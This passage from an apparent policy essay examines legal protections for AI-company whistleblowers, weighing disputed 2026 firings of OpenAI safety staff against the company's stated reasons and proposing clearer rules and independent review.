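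Grassley's bill might not have helped Kokotajlo much either. It bars punishment for reporting to the authorities, whereas OpenAI threatened his shares because he wouldn't sign a silencing agreement. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to name the loss of shares as a form of retaliation and to make it illegal merely to impose such an agreement. The Securities and Exchange Commission already has a rule against imposing them in finance, and one case brought a penalty of $18 million. Koch, one of Sayidali's co-authors, founded an organization that supports AI whistleblowers, so the group is not neutral, but the finance rule shows that a ban on silencing agreements is workable.

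### The executive who opposed "adult mode"

In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed "adult mode", a planned feature that would let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Sayidali and colleagues write that she had objected to the launch and raised child-safety concerns in the weeks before she was fired.

OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with the concerns she had raised. It cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Nobody has published evidence that would settle the matter.

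The timing is suspicious but not strong evidence. An executive whose job includes objecting to risky products will nearly always have objected to something shortly before she leaves. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had opened its inquiry into her conduct only after she objected, or had treated similar accusations against other executives more leniently.

In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had indefinitely shelved adult mode, the product she had opposed. The decision doesn't establish why OpenAI fired her, since a company can drop a product for commercial reasons or accept a critic's view after dismissing her for something else.

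SB 53 was already in force in January, but it probably would not have protected her objections, because exposing children to sexual material, though a serious harm, is not a catastrophic risk as the statute defines it. California's general law could have protected her if she had reasonable cause to believe that the launch would break a law and told someone with authority over her.

### The October 2026 firings

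On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator. Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

OpenAI accused the three researchers it fired of mishandling sensitive information outside its procedures. It later described a pattern of misconduct with several violations (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that early stories suggested some material had gone to an outside safety organization, but OpenAI did not link the firings to METR in its response to Fortune.

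The three replied on October 8 in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. The table gives their answers and what Korbak and Wang say OpenAI told them.

| Subject | The accusation or rumor | The researchers' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with METR | Korbak says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job. OpenAI was still writing its rules for an unprecedented investigation, and he tried to follow them as they stood |
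| Work with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning readable | The letter mentions no specific charge against Balesni | He discussed the work with directors and top executives, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material |
| An executive's email | Wang says OpenAI told her that she had accessed it | She had access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. She opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes |
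| An article in The Information about OpenAI's Astra model | A suspicion that they were the source | They were not, and the article harmed their own work |
| A memo to the board | A rumor about someone sharing it | OpenAI never raised it with them, and they believe the assumption behind it is mistaken |

OpenAI responded the next day that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it couldn't do its work without a high degree of trust, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. When Forlini's article appeared on October 9, OpenAI had not disclosed which acts broke its rules.

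Wang's answer is the easiest to check because OpenAI should have records of when she asked to lose access to the inbox and when she reported opening the email. Korbak's is harder to assess because the letter doesn't describe what he sent to METR. Even if he made every effort to follow the rules, they were unsettled, and he could still have broken one.

The main disagreement is about how settled the rules were. OpenAI says the three violated clear policies, while Korbak and colleagues say the company was developing the relevant policies during the investigation. OpenAI could support its side by publishing the policy that applied in August, with its date, which wouldn't reveal any secrets about its models.

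Both sides could also be partly right. Korbak might have broken a rule while doing his job honestly, and OpenAI might have been less forgiving because the investigation had embarrassed it. That motive can matter under SB 53, because a protected report needs only to have contributed to the dismissal. But METR is a private nonprofit, so telling it about a danger doesn't count as a protected report. Balesni's discussions with directors might count if they concerned a specific catastrophic danger. Wang's account of the email doesn't describe a warning.

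This is a problem for the plan to let outside evaluators into AI companies. An evaluator with an employee's access learns most from staff who speak frankly, but American law gives those staff little protection if the company later objects to what they said.

### How a justified dismissal can silence other people

Even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three firings, colleagues would have seen three safety researchers lose their jobs, two of them after working on an embarrassing investigation. Those colleagues would not have seen the evidence, so anyone whose work involves METR would have to guess which emails were safe to send.

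Dismissals could make remaining staff less willing to raise concerns. As a rough illustration, an engineer might have $2 million in shares that she would lose if the company fired her. If she thinks raising a concern carries a 5% risk of dismissal, her expected cost is $100,000. If seeing colleagues dismissed raises her estimate to 15%, the expected cost rises to $300,000, and she may leave an equally serious concern to someone else.

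Wang warned employees who raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups that "you could be next". Staff who believe her may become more cautious, even if she is wrong about OpenAI's reasons. Thiokol demoted Allan McDonald after he testified about Challenger, and his colleagues could have become more cautious too if Congress hadn't intervened.

A company's silence about why it dismissed an employee is weak evidence for or against retaliation. Explaining the dismissal might reveal a secret the employee had mishandled, invade the employee's privacy or lead to a defamation suit. A company that had retaliated would also have reasons to stay silent.

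Clear written rules would help, and the three asked OpenAI to spell out how employees may work with outside safety groups. A company could also ask an independent lawyer to review every dismissal of safety staff and publish only whether the evidence supported the stated reason. Colleagues would then have more reliable information than rumor, and the details could stay private.

### Secrets that companies should protect

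AI companies have some information that shouldn't get out. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, could run the model without the company's safeguards. Test results might show which questions get useful answers about making a pathogen, and a report on an unfixed software flaw could help attackers. Grassley's bill treats weak security as a danger worth reporting, and some OpenAI employees had complained for years that too many people could see the company's code. A company that never disciplined anyone for mishandling such material would be taking safety less seriously.

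"A Right to Warn" accepted that companies may protect their trade secrets. But one confidentiality rule can cover both a training method, which would help a rival, and a warning that executives rejected, which would mainly embarrass the company. The researcher in the example could tell the public that the model helps people make a pathogen without explaining how, but her contract may treat the warning as just as secret as the instructions.

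Sending warnings to a regulator is a sensible compromise, because officials can examine secret material without publishing it. But it works only if officials can also act on the warnings, and in the United States they often can't. The public learned of the two employees who warned OpenAI's executives about monitoring because they gave their emails to the New York Times. Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill would protect employees who did that.
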